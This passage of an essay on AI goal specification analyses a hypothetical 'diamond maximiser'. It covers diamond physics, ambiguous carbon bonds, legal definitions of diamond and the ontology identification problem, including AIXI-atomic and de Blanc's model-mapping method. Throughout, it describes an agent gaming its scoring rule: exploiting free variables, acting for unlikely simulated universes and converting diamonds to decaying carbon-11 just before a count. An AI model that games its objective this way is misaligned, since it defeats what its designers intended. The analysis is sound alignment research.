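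The samples kept the diamond structure at every pressure from 0.8 to 2 terapascals, the latter more than five times the pressure at the Earth's core. Lazicki and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the bonds. Turning diamond into BC8 requires breaking at least 1.5 bonds per atom, with a predicted energy barrier of about 2.5 electronvolts per atom. But the experiments lasted only about ten nanoseconds and the team couldn't reliably measure the temperature, so an agent couldn't infer from the result what would happen in the centre of a planet over a million years.

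Later work suggests that diamond does eventually turn into another carbon phase, BC8, under enough pressure. Nguyen-Cong, Willman and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Metastability of Diamond and its Transformation to BC8 Post-Diamond Phase*, simulated millions of atoms and found that BC8 should be reachable only in a narrow range of pressures and temperatures, where the diamond begins to melt and BC8 crystals grow in the liquid. *From diamond to BC8 to simple cubic and back* (2025) found other routes in simulation, including one from hexagonal diamond at 1.8 terapascals and 4,000 kelvin. *Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures* (2026) then reported experimental evidence of BC8 from X-ray diffraction.

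A change from diamond to BC8 would not affect the agent's score, because atoms in both structures have four carbon neighbours. It might matter a good deal to the goal's author, who asked for diamond and would get a planet with a BC8 core. Still higher pressures could lower the score, because the 2025 simulations found that diamond squeezed beyond 2 terapascals tends to turn into simple cubic carbon, in which each atom has six nearest neighbours. If all six count as bonded, the atom scores nothing, so the agent would avoid making a ball large enough to reach that pressure.

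### How the time clause sets the size

Adding up the time each atom stays bonded to four others, instead of counting such atoms at one moment, gives a very different answer. The figures that follow are estimated from textbook formulas and don't come from Yudkowsky or any other published source. They assume that the agent divides a fixed amount of carbon into balls of equal size that all last equally long.

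Small balls lose more at the surface. Diamond contains about 1.76 × 10^29 atoms per cubic metre, and a typical crystal face has about 1.8 × 10^19 atoms per square metre that lack a fourth neighbour. Dividing the surface atoms by the total gives a lost share of about:

3 × (1.8 × 10^19) / (1.76 × 10^29 × R) ≈ 3.1 × 10^-10 / R

with R in metres.

Large balls lose time instead. According to general relativity, clocks run more slowly deeper in a gravitational field, so an atom inside a heavy ball accumulates slightly less time than one far from any mass. Averaged over a uniform ball, the lost share is (6/5)GM/(Rc²), where M is the ball's mass and c is the speed of light. For diamond, this comes to about 1.3 × 10^-23 × R². (Strictly, Minkowski's spacetime contains no gravity, so this reads his interval as the time that a real clock would record.)

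| Radius of ball | Lost at the surface | Lost to slow clocks | Average loss per atom in a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 mm (one carat) | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 7 × 10^-29 | 130 years |
| 1 km | 3.1 × 10^-13 | 1.3 × 10^-17 | 2.7 hours |
| 23 km | 1.3 × 10^-14 | 7 × 10^-15 | 11 minutes |
| 7,400 km (mass of the Earth) | 4 × 10^-17 | 7.2 × 10^-10 | 9 months |
| 24,000 km | 1.3 × 10^-17 | 7.6 × 10^-9 | 8 years |

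The total loss is smallest at the radius where a small increase reduces the loss at the surface by as much as it adds to the loss from slower clocks. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives R³ = 3.1 × 10^-10 / (2 × 1.3 × 10^-23), or a radius of about 23 kilometres. An Earth mass of carbon would make about 34 million such balls. The pressure at the centre of each would be about nine atmospheres, far too low for BC8, so the time clause happens to prevent that substitution.

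The agent would also have to consider how the balls slow one another's clocks. Packed together, 34 million of them would have about the same effect as a single planet. Spread over a region the size of Neptune's orbit, they would add a loss of only about 10^-15, but they would have to orbit, which also slows clocks, or resist their mutual attraction in some other way.

Heat is also motion, and at room temperature the vibration of the atoms causes a loss of roughly 2 parts in 10^13, about ten times the combined loss from the surface and gravity of a 23-kilometre ball. Cooling the balls would therefore matter more than getting their size exactly right. Some vibration remains even at absolute zero. The loss from it is around 1 part in 10^11, but this is nearly the same for a ball of any size, so it wouldn't affect the choice of size.

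The estimate leaves out compression, rotation, radiation damage, impurities, and the fuel and time needed to build the balls, any of which could outweigh such small savings. An agent might reasonably ignore the best radius if finishing sooner meant that each atom spent even one extra second as diamond.

The answer so far ignores the fact that diamond slowly turns into graphite at low pressure, which could change it completely. Lazicki and colleagues note that this takes geological timescales. Near absolute zero, the atoms would have almost no heat to carry them over the energy barrier, so cold balls of diamond should survive. If the agent couldn't keep them cold, it might do better with planets. At low temperature, diamond is more stable than graphite above about 1.7 gigapascals. In a diamond ball with the mass of the Earth, only the outer 65 kilometres or so, containing about 3% of the atoms,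 would be below that pressure. Larger balls would protect a larger share of their atoms, and this gain would far exceed the loss from slower clocks. The agent would then have a reason to keep adding carbon until the pressure was high enough for BC8 to replace diamond.

Dahl and colleagues note that nanometre-sized diamonds with hydrogen on their surfaces are more stable than graphite under the conditions in an oil reservoir. Making them would be another way to avoid graphite, but not a useful one, because too few of their carbon atoms are bonded to four others. In cyclohexamantane, for example, only one in thirteen is.

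The score also has no end date, so any plan that preserves some diamond forever would have an infinite score. A diamond pebble and a galaxy of diamond, each preserved forever, would score the same. The designer would need a further rule for comparing endless histories, such as a cut-off date or a discount on later years, and the agent would optimise for that rule as well.

This is what we would expect from Russell's observation about unconstrained variables. The definition doesn't mention size, temperature or spacing, so the agent sets all three to whatever raises the score. Someone who asked for diamond and pictured a heap of gems would be surprised to get millions of frozen balls, each as wide as a city and out of sight of its neighbours. Yudkowsky probably chose the interval to make the score independent of the observer, and nothing on the page suggests he meant it to determine the size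 of the diamonds.

But the balls are still diamond, even though the agent pushed the free variables a long way, because the bonding clause fixes the structure around each atom. An author who wanted as much diamond as possible, and nothing else, would have little reason to complain. The definition succeeds here, provided the agent keeps its diamonds cold or small enough to avoid BC8.

### Natural diamonds

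A definition can fit a substance well and still leave out what some people mean by its name. In its guidance on how jewellers may use the word "diamond", the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2011) defined it as "a natural mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric system", with a stated hardness, density and refractive index. Isometric crystals are cubic, so this definition excludes lonsdaleite, which Yudkowsky's includes.

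The FTC's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) removed the word "natural" from its definition of a diamond. Laboratories could by then make stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones, and the FTC concluded that these were diamonds too. Sellers still had to make clear that such stones weren't mined.

Laboratory producers were delighted, but much of the traditional trade was not. The magazine JCK reported that Martin Rapaport, chairman of a diamond-trading group, complained to the trade that the new definition focused on physical properties instead of scarcity and value. He had a commercial interest in the answer, but he was right that stones with the same structure can differ in value. Two such stones can sell for very different prices because one was mined and the other was made in a laboratory.

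Other authorities still treat origin as part of what "diamond" means. GJEPC's *BIS Standards Align with Global Consumer Protection Guidelines for Diamonds*, from India's gem and jewellery export council, explains that under the revised Indian standard "diamond" refers only to natural stones. Singla's *ASA Upholds Complaints Over Unqualified Use of 'Diamond' in Lab-Grown Jewellery Advertising* (2026) describes a British dispute over online advertisements by the retailer Novita Diamonds, which argued that its laboratory-grown stones met the scientific definition. The Advertising Standards Authority accepted that they shared the properties of mined diamonds but ruled against the advertisements because many buyers would want to know where the stones came from.

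The name for manufactured diamonds is still disputed. The FTC dropped "synthetic" from its list of recommended terms in 2018, but CIBJO, the international jewellery confederation, has since decided to make it the only accepted term, according to the September 2026 update of National Jeweler's *8 Key Changes the FTC Made to the Jewelry Guides* (2018).

This disagreement would affect nearly everything a diamond maximiser made. Every ball it built would be synthetic, so none would count as diamond under the Indian standard. Even the FTC's guidance reserves the unqualified word "diamond" for stones with at least 17 polished facets, so the agent's smooth balls would have to be advertised as "rough diamond".

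Restricting the atom count to natural diamonds wouldn't be straightforward, because two identical crystals can have different histories. Yudkowsky's score does cover whole histories, so a designer could count only crystals that form inside a planet. The agent might then move carbon-rich rock into a planet's mantle and wait, and people would still have to judge whether the resulting crystals were natural.

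## Is "covalently bonded" itself exact?

The jewellers' dispute is about the word "diamond", which Yudkowsky's definition replaces with a count of bonds. That helps only if it is clear which atoms are bonded. Chemists agree on this for nearly all the molecules they handle, but they have several tests for a bond, and the tests give different results for a few molecules.

### The official wording

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) maintains chemistry's standard vocabulary. Under its entry *bond* (1997), a bond exists when the forces between two atoms or groups of atoms produce an aggregate stable enough "to make it convenient for the chemist" to treat it as a separate molecular species. Convenience depends on the chemist, since someone who studies flames works with fragments that last a tiny fraction of a second and someone who sells solvents doesn't. A separate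 IUPAC entry is broad enough to include even the weak bonds that link two oxygen molecules into O4.

The word "covalently" narrows the meaning of "bonded". IUPAC defines a covalent bond as a region of relatively high electron density between nuclei that arises at least partly from shared electrons, with an attractive force and a characteristic distance, but it gives no figure for "relatively high". IUPAC's 2021 wording refers to shared electron *pairs*, which matters when two atoms share only one electron.

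### Four tests

In practice, chemists rely on quantities they can measure or calculate. The simplest is the distance between nuclei. Many programs that draw molecules treat two carbon atoms as bonded if this distance is below some cut-off. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 1.54 ångströms (Å) apart, where one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.

Under an energy test, two atoms count as bonded if pulling them apart takes enough energy, usually given in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol).

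Another test uses electron density. A ridge of density, called a bond path, normally runs between two bonded nuclei, and its lowest point is the bond critical point. Chemists calculate the Laplacian of the density at this point, a number that is negative where electrons bunch together and positive where they thin out. It is normally negative for an ordinary covalent bond between carbon atoms.

The last test uses orbitals, the mathematical functions that describe where electrons are likely to be. Two atoms count as bonded if their orbitals overlap and reinforce each other between the nuclei. X-rays can measure electron density, but different sets of orbitals can describe the same molecule equally well.

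### Propellane

[1.1.1]Propellane is a cage of five carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. Three of the carbons form bridges between the two at the ends, so each end carbon has three undisputed carbon neighbours. If the end carbons are also bonded to each other, each has four carbon neighbours and two of the molecule's atoms count toward the diamond score. Otherwise none do. For comparison, bicyclopentane has the same cage with a hydrogen atom attached at each end, and chemists draw no bond between its end carbons.

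The end carbons of propellane are about 1.60 Å apart, only slightly further apart than neighbouring carbons in diamond, so most distance tests would count them as bonded. In bicyclopentane the gap is about 1.88 Å.

Energy is harder to judge because nobody can break the central link and leave the rest of the molecule intact. *The "Inverted Bonds" Revisited* (Laplaza, Contreras-Garcia and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier estimates of about 60 and 77 kcal/mol and arrives at about 50. The calculation that gave 77 put the undisputed bond in ethane only 19 kcal/mol higher. All three figures suggest a real bond. But Laplaza and colleagues also found 15 to 20 kcal/mol of bonding between the end carbons of bicyclopentane, so a low enough energy threshold would count those carbons as bonded too.

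The density test gives mixed results. Propellane has a bond critical point between its end carbons, but the total density there is similar to that in bicyclopentane. Karadakov, Stewart and Cooper (2023), in *Magnetic Shielding Analysis of Bonding in [1.1.1]Propellane*, report that an early calculation of the Laplacian gave −0.109, which suggests a covalent bond, but a later one gave +0.083 and measured densities gave +0.427. Their own two calculations also gave positive values. The change of sign is model error, since the molecule has only one true density. The better evidence suggests that the end carbons do not share an ordinary covalent bond.

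To test the overlap, Laplaza and colleagues simulated ethane with its hydrogen atoms forced toward the middle of the molecule, so that only the small rear lobes of the carbon atoms' orbitals could meet, as in propellane. As the angle between each carbon-hydrogen bond and the carbon-carbon line fell from 111 to 70 degrees, the carbon-carbon bond energy fell from 114 to about 6 kcal/mol. At 60 degrees, roughly the angle in propellane, they found no stable bond. They concluded that propellane's direct bond is "highly questionable" and that orbitals running through the bridges hold the end carbons together.

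Others disagree. Wu, Gu and colleagues, in *The inverted bond in [1.1.1]propellane is a charge-shift bond*, found a strong, direct bond that is neither covalent nor ionic in the classical sense. Its strength comes mainly from the mixing of two kinds of electron arrangement, one in which the atoms share two electrons and one in which a single atom has both. Shaik, Danovich and colleagues (2019), in *Charge-Shift Bonding*, treat such bonds as a class separate from covalent ones. Karadakov and colleagues instead found mainly covalent bonding, but spread across all five carbon atoms in a way that doesn't divide neatly into separate bonds.

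The diamond definition requires bonds that are covalent and between two atoms. Wu and colleagues describe a bond between the right two atoms, but it may not be covalent. The bonding that Karadakov and colleagues describe is covalent but may not be a bond between two atoms.

### Six neighbours

Hexamethylbenzene is a flat ring of six carbon atoms, each carrying a methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens). When it loses two electrons, it becomes a pyramid, with five ring carbons at the base and the sixth at the tip. Chemists proposed this structure in the 1970s, and Malischewski and Seppelt (2017) confirmed it with X-rays in *Crystal Structure Determination of the Pentagonal-Pyramidal Hexamethylbenzene Dication C6(CH3)62+*. The carbon at the tip has six carbon neighbours, five in the base and one in its methyl group.

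Science News' *Carbon can exceed four-bond limit* presented this as a broken rule. But according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Hexacoordinated Carbon Atom Detected* (2017), Malischewski says the four-bond rule still applies, and the five links to the base are longer and weaker than normal single bonds. In *The Pentagonal‐Pyramidal Hexamethylbenzene Dication*, Klein, Havenith and Knizia (2018) calculated that only four bonding orbitals involve the carbon at the tip. One joins it to its methyl group, and the other three spread over the base.

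The tip wouldn't add to the diamond score under a simple count of neighbours, because it has six if its links to the base count and one if they don't. Each of the five carbon atoms in the base is bonded to two others in the ring and to a methyl group, so it reaches four neighbours only if its link to the tip counts. The molecule therefore contains five qualifying atoms or none. Klein and colleagues' orbitals don't settle which, because three orbitals shared among five links don't supply a whole bond for each. Bond paths don't settle it either. *Bonding Analysis of Compounds with Unusual Coordination of Carbon* finds that they confirm six neighbours at the tip but needn't correspond to electron-pair bonds.

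### One shared electron

Linus Pauling proposed one-electron bonds in 1931, according to Chemistry World's *One-electron covalent bond between two carbons pushes limits of bonding*. *Direct evidence for a carbon–carbon one-electron σ-bond* (Shimajiri, Kawaguchi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reported one between carbon atoms. The team used iodine to remove one of the two electrons from an unusually long carbon-carbon bond in a hydrocarbon. X-rays showed the two atoms 2.921 Å apart, nearly twice the distance in diamond but closer than carbon atoms in separate molecules normally come.

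Each of these atoms has three other carbon neighbours, so the score again depends on one link. IUPAC's older wording, "sharing of electrons", could include it, but a requirement for electron pairs would exclude it. Rzepa (2024), in *A carbon-carbon one-electron bond! Or a weak carbon-carbon interaction?*, found that the molecule's ordinary carbon-carbon bonds lie in regions with a negative Laplacian, but this one doesn't. McDonald, in *Experimental confirmation of one electron bond between carbon atoms*, quotes the objection that nobody has shown the link meets IUPAC's definition. Shimajiri responded that the team wants to find out at what point a bond qualifies as covalent.

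### Bonds or bonding

In *Two Conceptions of the Chemical Bond* (2008), the philosopher Robin Hendry offered a way to understand these disagreements by distinguishing a structural conception of the bond from an energetic one. On the structural conception, a covalent bond is whatever physical thing fills the role of a bond in chemical explanations, such as a region of electron density that holds two particular atoms together. On the energetic conception, bonding is a property of the whole molecule. Two hydrogen atoms form a molecule because they have less energy together than apart, which doesn't require a separate object between them.

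Weisberg (2008), in *Challenges to the Structural Conception of Chemical Bonding*, compared several quantum-mechanical models of molecules and found that all but the simplest lacked key parts of the structural conception. Hettema (2007), responding to Weisberg's paper, which had already circulated, doubted that this was a problem for the covalent bond. Scerri (2022), in *A commentary on Weisberg's critique of the 'structural conception' of chemical bonding*, describes Hendry's two conceptions of the bond as equally valid.

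The diamond definition needs something like the structural conception, because it depends on how many atoms each atom is bonded to, and the energy of a whole molecule doesn't give that number. Relying on the structural conception is a serious difficulty for propellane but a much smaller one for diamond, where chemists have no trouble assigning bonds to pairs of neighbouring atoms.

### Choosing a cut-off

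A designer can remove the vagueness by picking one test and one threshold. The table uses distance as the test and shows how many carbon atoms would have exactly four carbon neighbours. Laplaza and colleagues calculated the distances in the two cages, and the others are textbook values.

| Carbon atoms count as bonded if closer than | Propellane | Bicyclopentane | Neopentane | Bulk diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
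| 1.56 Å | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | All |
| 1.70 Å | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | All |
| 2.00 Å | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | All |
| 2.40 Å | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | All |
| 2.93 Å | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | None |

Every row is an exact definition. Physics determines the distances but gives no reason to prefer one row to another, so a person has to choose.

The last cut-off is just wide enough to include the one-electron bond. But each atom in diamond also has twelve second-nearest neighbours at 2.52 Å, which would bring its total to sixteen instead of four, so diamond would score nothing. All five carbon atoms in neopentane, a gas, would count. A designer who widened the definition to include the bond reported in *Nature* would therefore give the agent a reason to convert diamond into neopentane.

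The definition also needs a time threshold. Hendry argues in *Structure as abstraction* that chemical structure is relative to scales of energy, time and length. Atoms in diamond vibrate, and the distance between neighbours varies by several hundredths of an ångström even near absolute zero. If a cut-off of 1.56 Å were applied at every instant, intact bonds would keep dropping out of the score. The table avoids this by using average positions, but somebody must then decide how long to average over.

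### Why diamond mostly escapes

The obvious reply is that these molecules are rare and that bulk diamond passes every sensible test. In *An excursion from normal to Inverted C-C bonds shows a clear demarcation*, Shaik, Chen and colleagues give this some support. They examined 16 carbon-carbon bonds and found two distinct families. One contains ordinary covalent bonds, including ethane's, which closely resembles the bonds in diamond, and the other contains inverted bonds like propellane's.

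Rarity by itself is weak protection, since a maximiser can mass-produce anything that scores well. The mass needed per counted atom matters more. If both end carbons count, propellane needs about 33 units of mass per counted atom, compared with 12 for diamond. No structure can need less than about 12, because every counted atom is itself a carbon atom of that mass. Bulk diamond already reaches this limit, so if matter is the scarce resource, a disputed structure can at best tie with it. The pyramid is at a further disadvantage because it exists only in extremely strong acid at low temperatures.

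The agent might still use bonds that may not count as covalent at the surface of its diamonds. On a ball with a radius of 23 kilometres, this could affect only about one atom in 10^14, which the author would never notice.

The reply fails if a disputed structure ties with diamond and is easier to make. This could happen if the designer accepts any bond path as a bond. If two sheets of graphene were laid so that every atom faced another, there would probably be bond paths across the gap. Each atom already has three bonds within its own sheet, so it would then have four, and the pair of sheets would need 12 units of mass per counted atom, exactly as diamond does. The agent would have to keep the sheets aligned and each pair away from the next. But if that took less energy than making diamond, the designer would get something close to graphite.

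A weaker agent with a limited budget could go wrong even without a tie in mass, as with the rubber in chewing gum. It is unlikely to choose propellane or the pyramid because they are so hard to make and keep, though this depends on the price of chemicals as well as on the definition.

The designer's best option is probably to require a pair of atoms to pass several tests at once before counting them as bonded. Requiring a negative Laplacian, for example, would exclude the weak contact between the graphene sheets and keep the bonds in diamond. Leaving out propellane doesn't matter to a designer who wants diamond, but accepting the graphene sheets could defeat the goal entirely.

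Even a cautious distance threshold can fail under unfamiliar conditions. At a pressure of 1 terapascal, second-nearest neighbours in diamond are only about 2.0 Å apart. With a cut-off of 2.40 Å, which works at ordinary pressure, each atom would be counted as bonded to far more than four others and would no longer qualify as diamond.

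## What happens to a physical definition when physics is revised?

Any test for a bond depends on there being atoms to bond, and physicists have changed their account of atoms. In 1900 a chemist could still treat a carbon atom as a unit without parts. By 1932 physicists had found that it contains electrons, protons and neutrons. A designer who defined diamond physically in 1900 would have used a theory that was soon replaced. This kind of change could break Tegmark's guarantee that physical goals stay well defined.

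### An agent that knows only classical atoms

Yudkowsky works through such a case in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, using an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic. It is based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. AIXI itself can't maximise diamond because its explanations are arbitrary programs that predict what its camera will record, and there is no general way to look inside such a program and count the diamonds.

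Yudkowsky therefore restricts the explanations. AIXI-atomic considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, as physicists understood them around 1900. Each atom is a token with a type number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is covalently bonded to. The score is the number of type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens. Propellane causes no trouble here, because the agent reads the bonds off a list instead of inferring them.

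The example also gives the agent two things a real agent wouldn't have. Its simulations reproduce everything physicists had observed when they built the agent, including effects that classical physics gets wrong, such as how much ultraviolet light a hot object gives off. Each simulated universe also contains one computer that runs the agent, with a known rule for turning the simulated light that reaches its camera into picture data.

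The agent assigns each universe an initial probability and updates it as camera data arrive. For each available action, it simulates the universes and counts the qualifying tokens, then takes the action with the highest expected count over some finite period. As long as experiments agree with the classical model of atoms, it should make diamond.

AIXI-atomic then sees the results of quantum and nuclear experiments. A physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic can't, because every universe it can consider is made only of classical atoms. The simplest explanation available to it, though far-fetched, is that an enormous computer built of classical atoms simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the camera records.

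If that hypothesis were true, the diamonds in front of the camera would be data in a simulation. The only real type-6 atoms would be in the outer universe that houses the computer, so the agent would choose its actions for their effect there. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what the agent would do. It might try to influence the computer's hardware, perhaps by making the simulation harder to run. It would turn the graphite around it into diamond only if that happened to help.

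### No carbon left to count

Letting the agent believe in quarks wouldn't fix this. Suppose it can consider universes made of quarks, but its score still looks for type-6 tokens and returns the same constant, c, for any universe that has none. The expected score of an action a is then:

E[U | a] = p × N(a) + (1 − p) × c

Here p is the probability that the universe consists of classical atoms, and N(a) is the expected number of qualifying atoms if it does. The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the choice, however small p becomes. Even if p is one in a million, the agent prefers an action that would add a single atom of diamond in a classical universe to one that would turn a whole planet into diamond in the real one. As Yudkowsky puts it, the agent cares only about *fundamental* carbon. Because it is indifferent to everything made of quarks, it behaves the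 same way as an agent that refuses to believe in them.

AIXI-atomic's definition of diamond gives a definite answer for every universe, so it has no borderline cases like propellane. In our universe it suffers from loss of reference, meaning that nothing here is the kind of object the definition counts. A real diamond therefore scores no higher than any other object, and moving a threshold couldn't change that.

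A nurse who reads a note saying to balance the humours will give up on it after finding no humours to balance. But a maximiser keeps ranking its actions by whatever difference they still make to the score, so it ends up acting for the least plausible universes in which its goal still means something. Even an exact definition can therefore lead to edge instantiation when its terms no longer refer to anything.

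The comparison with humours may be too pessimistic, though. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, separates goals that turn out to have no object, like finding a sister who never existed, from goals whose object the new theory describes in finer detail. The move from atoms to subatomic particles is an example of the second case. Diamonds still existed after the discovery of the nucleus, and people can easily update the 1900 definition by replacing "carbon atom" with "atom whose nucleus has six protons". Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding. People do it by common sense, but a machine needs a rule, and he lists finding one as an open problem.

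### A corridor with an extra place

Peter de Blanc made an early attempt at such a rule in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His agent has a score for each state in its old model of the world, and a new model that it believes is more accurate. De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. The score of a new state is then the average of the old scores, weighted by those probabilities.

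The map depends only on how the two models behave. What their states are called makes no difference. De Blanc also uses a second map, written here as ψ, that goes from the old states to the new ones, and he chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. For each action x, a table T(x) gives the chance of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the search minimises:

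Σ D(T₁(x) ‖ ψ T₀(x) φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ) + Σ D(T₀(x) ‖ φ T₁(x) ψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, which is zero when they match. The sums run over all the actions. To calculate the first term, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the new model predicts directly. The second term compares the sensor readings, and the other two do the same in the opposite direction. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the tables the wrong shape to multiply. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

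De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. Different starts led to different answers, so he took the best of ten. The last column of the table shows his map applied to a goal he didn't try.

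| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the third place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With de Blanc's own goal, the agent walks to the new right end, as most people would expect. So at least one goal can survive a change of model without anyone rewriting it by hand.

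The other goal is harder to translate. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the one next to the right end. In the new corridor those are different places, and the map matches the goal more closely to the one next to the right end. That is correct if the owner wanted the agent near a door at that end, but wrong if the owner wanted it three paces from a socket on the left. Neither model contains the owner's reason, so comparing them can't show which place is right.

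The method also treats states alike if they look and behave alike to the agent. If the new model distinguished real diamonds from imitations, but none of the agent's sensors or actions could tell them apart, both would match the old state "diamond" and count toward the goal.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The corridor needs two maps with 20 entries each. A patch of crystal with 100 sites that may each hold a carbon atom has 2^100 possible states, so a map between two models of that size would have about 10^60 entries. A one-carat diamond contains about 10^22 atoms. De Blanc's introduction also mentions an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and then switches from classical to quantum physics. This case is much closer to AIXI-atomic's problem, and he leaves it unsolved.

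### Waismann's gold

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a similar difficulty in 1945, for people rather than machines. He held that most empirical concepts are "not delimited in all possible directions", and called this their open texture. Gold seems to have an exact definition, he wrote, perhaps through the characteristic lines in its spectrum. But suppose somebody found a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, and also gave off a new sort of radiation. Would it be gold? Such things don't happen, but they might, and then people would have to modify the definition.

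According to *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann distinguished this from the vagueness of words like "heap" and "pink", which people already use loosely and could make more precise. People can apply "gold" without difficulty until a strange sample turns up, and they can't write a rule for that sample beforehand without knowing what to expect.

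Ben-Yami objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate what a word means from what anyone can know, and that he seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. Both objections seem fair for ordinary speech, where habit and example draw many boundaries. But the second matters less for a program with a hand-written score, because the written rule is its only boundary.

Code that counts nuclei with 79 protons would immediately class Waismann's radiating substance as gold if the substance contained such nuclei. Waismann thought people would have to decide this case, but the code would settle it without anyone deciding, so the term's open texture wouldn't show up as doubt. If that classification scores highly, a maximiser will seek out such cases.

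Shapiro and Roberts don't find open texture alarming. They argue that a word needs to be clear only in the normal range of cases, and that language can change when other cases come up. That works for people, who meet odd cases one at a time and can discuss them. But a maximiser leaves the normal range whenever the score is higher outside it, and by default a fixed scoring rule does not change in response.

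### Whatever these samples share

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam defended an account of words like "gold" that seems to avoid the problem. On their view, people attached the word to some samples, and it refers to anything with the same inner structure as those samples, whatever that turns out to be, rather than to whatever fits a description. A goldsmith in 1700 was therefore already talking about the element with 79 protons. When people discovered atomic number, they learned more about gold, but the word still referred to the same thing. Shapiro and Roberts, who take no side on the metaphysics, report that many philosophers therefore exempt such "natural kind" terms from open texture.

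This suggests a different way to program a diamond maximiser. The designer gives it a box of diamonds and tells it to make as much as possible of whatever structure they share. When the agent learns about nuclei, it examines the box again and revises its description of that structure. It would still have to find the box in its new model of the world, but otherwise its goal should survive the change in physics.

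However, the stones in the box have many properties in common. Philosophers call this the qua-problem, and *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* (Schloeder, 2025) reviews the attempts to solve it. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher add some description and a set of foils, which are things the word doesn't apply to. The word then refers to the structure that helps cause the described properties in every sample and is missing from every foil. This version is closest to something a programmer could use, so it is worth trying on diamond, with graphite and glass as the foils.

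| Possible shared structure | Gem diamonds | Graphite and glass | Lonsdaleite | Diamond made of carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, in a cubic crystal | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours and at most seven neutrons | Yes | No | Yes | No |

All three structures fit the samples and the foils, but they classify the last two materials differently. The designer could add lonsdaleite to the samples or the foils, but only after hearing of it. The cases that matter most to a maximiser are materials that nobody has made yet, and the designer can't add those to either set.

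J. T. Reinikainen's solution does better. Under it, the word refers to the property that explains most of the other properties and why they occur together, as molecular structure does for water. For diamond, that is probably the network of bonds, which explains the hardness, transparency and high melting point. The number of neutrons explains hardly any of these. A machine that followed this rule would choose the first row, which is close to Yudkowsky's definition.

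But the rule works only once somebody has specified which properties need explaining. Bonds explain why a diamond scratches glass, but not why mined diamonds cost more than synthetic ones. Putnam himself wrote that "Importance is an interest-relative notion", though he thought the important properties of a substance were normally structural. That default would suit an author who wants as much diamond as possible, but not a jeweller. The machine could not determine from the contents of the box which of them it was working for.

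### Protons and neutrons

Chemists once had to make this kind of choice. In 1913 Frederick Soddy reported that more than forty substances shared ten places in the periodic table. Those in the same place had different weights but could not be separated chemically. One of them, then called radium G, was the end product of radium's decay. It behaved exactly like lead, but its calculated weight was 206.0, while the listed weight of ordinary lead was 207.1. Soddy predicted that such end products would be lead. His colleague Alexander Russell had suggested that radium G was a different element that couldn't be separated from lead.

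According to Schloeder, chemists used both ways of speaking interchangeably for about ten years before they settled on "isotopes" of a single element. He finds no sign that anyone argued about what lead really was, and concludes that the chemists made a decision, whereas Kripke's account requires a discovery. A defender of Kripke could reply that there was a right answer all along, but chemists cared more about keeping the periodic table tidy. Schloeder answers that overriding a fact for the sake of tidiness is bad science, and that nothing suggests these chemists were doing bad science.

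Chemists seldom discuss semantics, so the absence of an argument is weak evidence. Proton number also wasn't an arbitrary choice, since it explains nearly all of an element's chemistry. But Schloeder is right that it suited chemists in particular. Reactor engineers care a great deal whether they have uranium-235 or uranium-238, and they might have given the two different names if they had chosen the vocabulary.

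Yudkowsky's definition of diamond counts every isotope of carbon. But the Arbital page on ontology identification also suggests that an agent could find carbon in an unfamiliar model by searching for things made of six smaller things of one type, six of a second and six of a third. If the three types are electrons, protons and neutrons, this describes only carbon-12 and excludes carbon-13 and carbon-14. About 98.9% of natural carbon is carbon-12. An atom in a natural diamond would then count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, which is true of about 95% of atoms (0.989^5). Presumably nobody meant to exclude the heavier isotopes, but the agent would have a reason to remove them as well as boron.

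Once neutrons are discovered, the definition also has a new free variable. If a carbon atom is any atom with six protons, the agent can choose whatever number of neutrons scores best. Suppose that protons and neutrons are the scarce resource and that the agent can easily rebuild nuclei. It could then make 9% more atoms of carbon-11 than of carbon-12 from the same supply, but carbon-11 decays into boron with a half-life of about 20 minutes. If the score counted atoms at a single moment, the agent might convert its diamonds to carbon-11 just before the count, leaving their owner with mostly boron within an hour.

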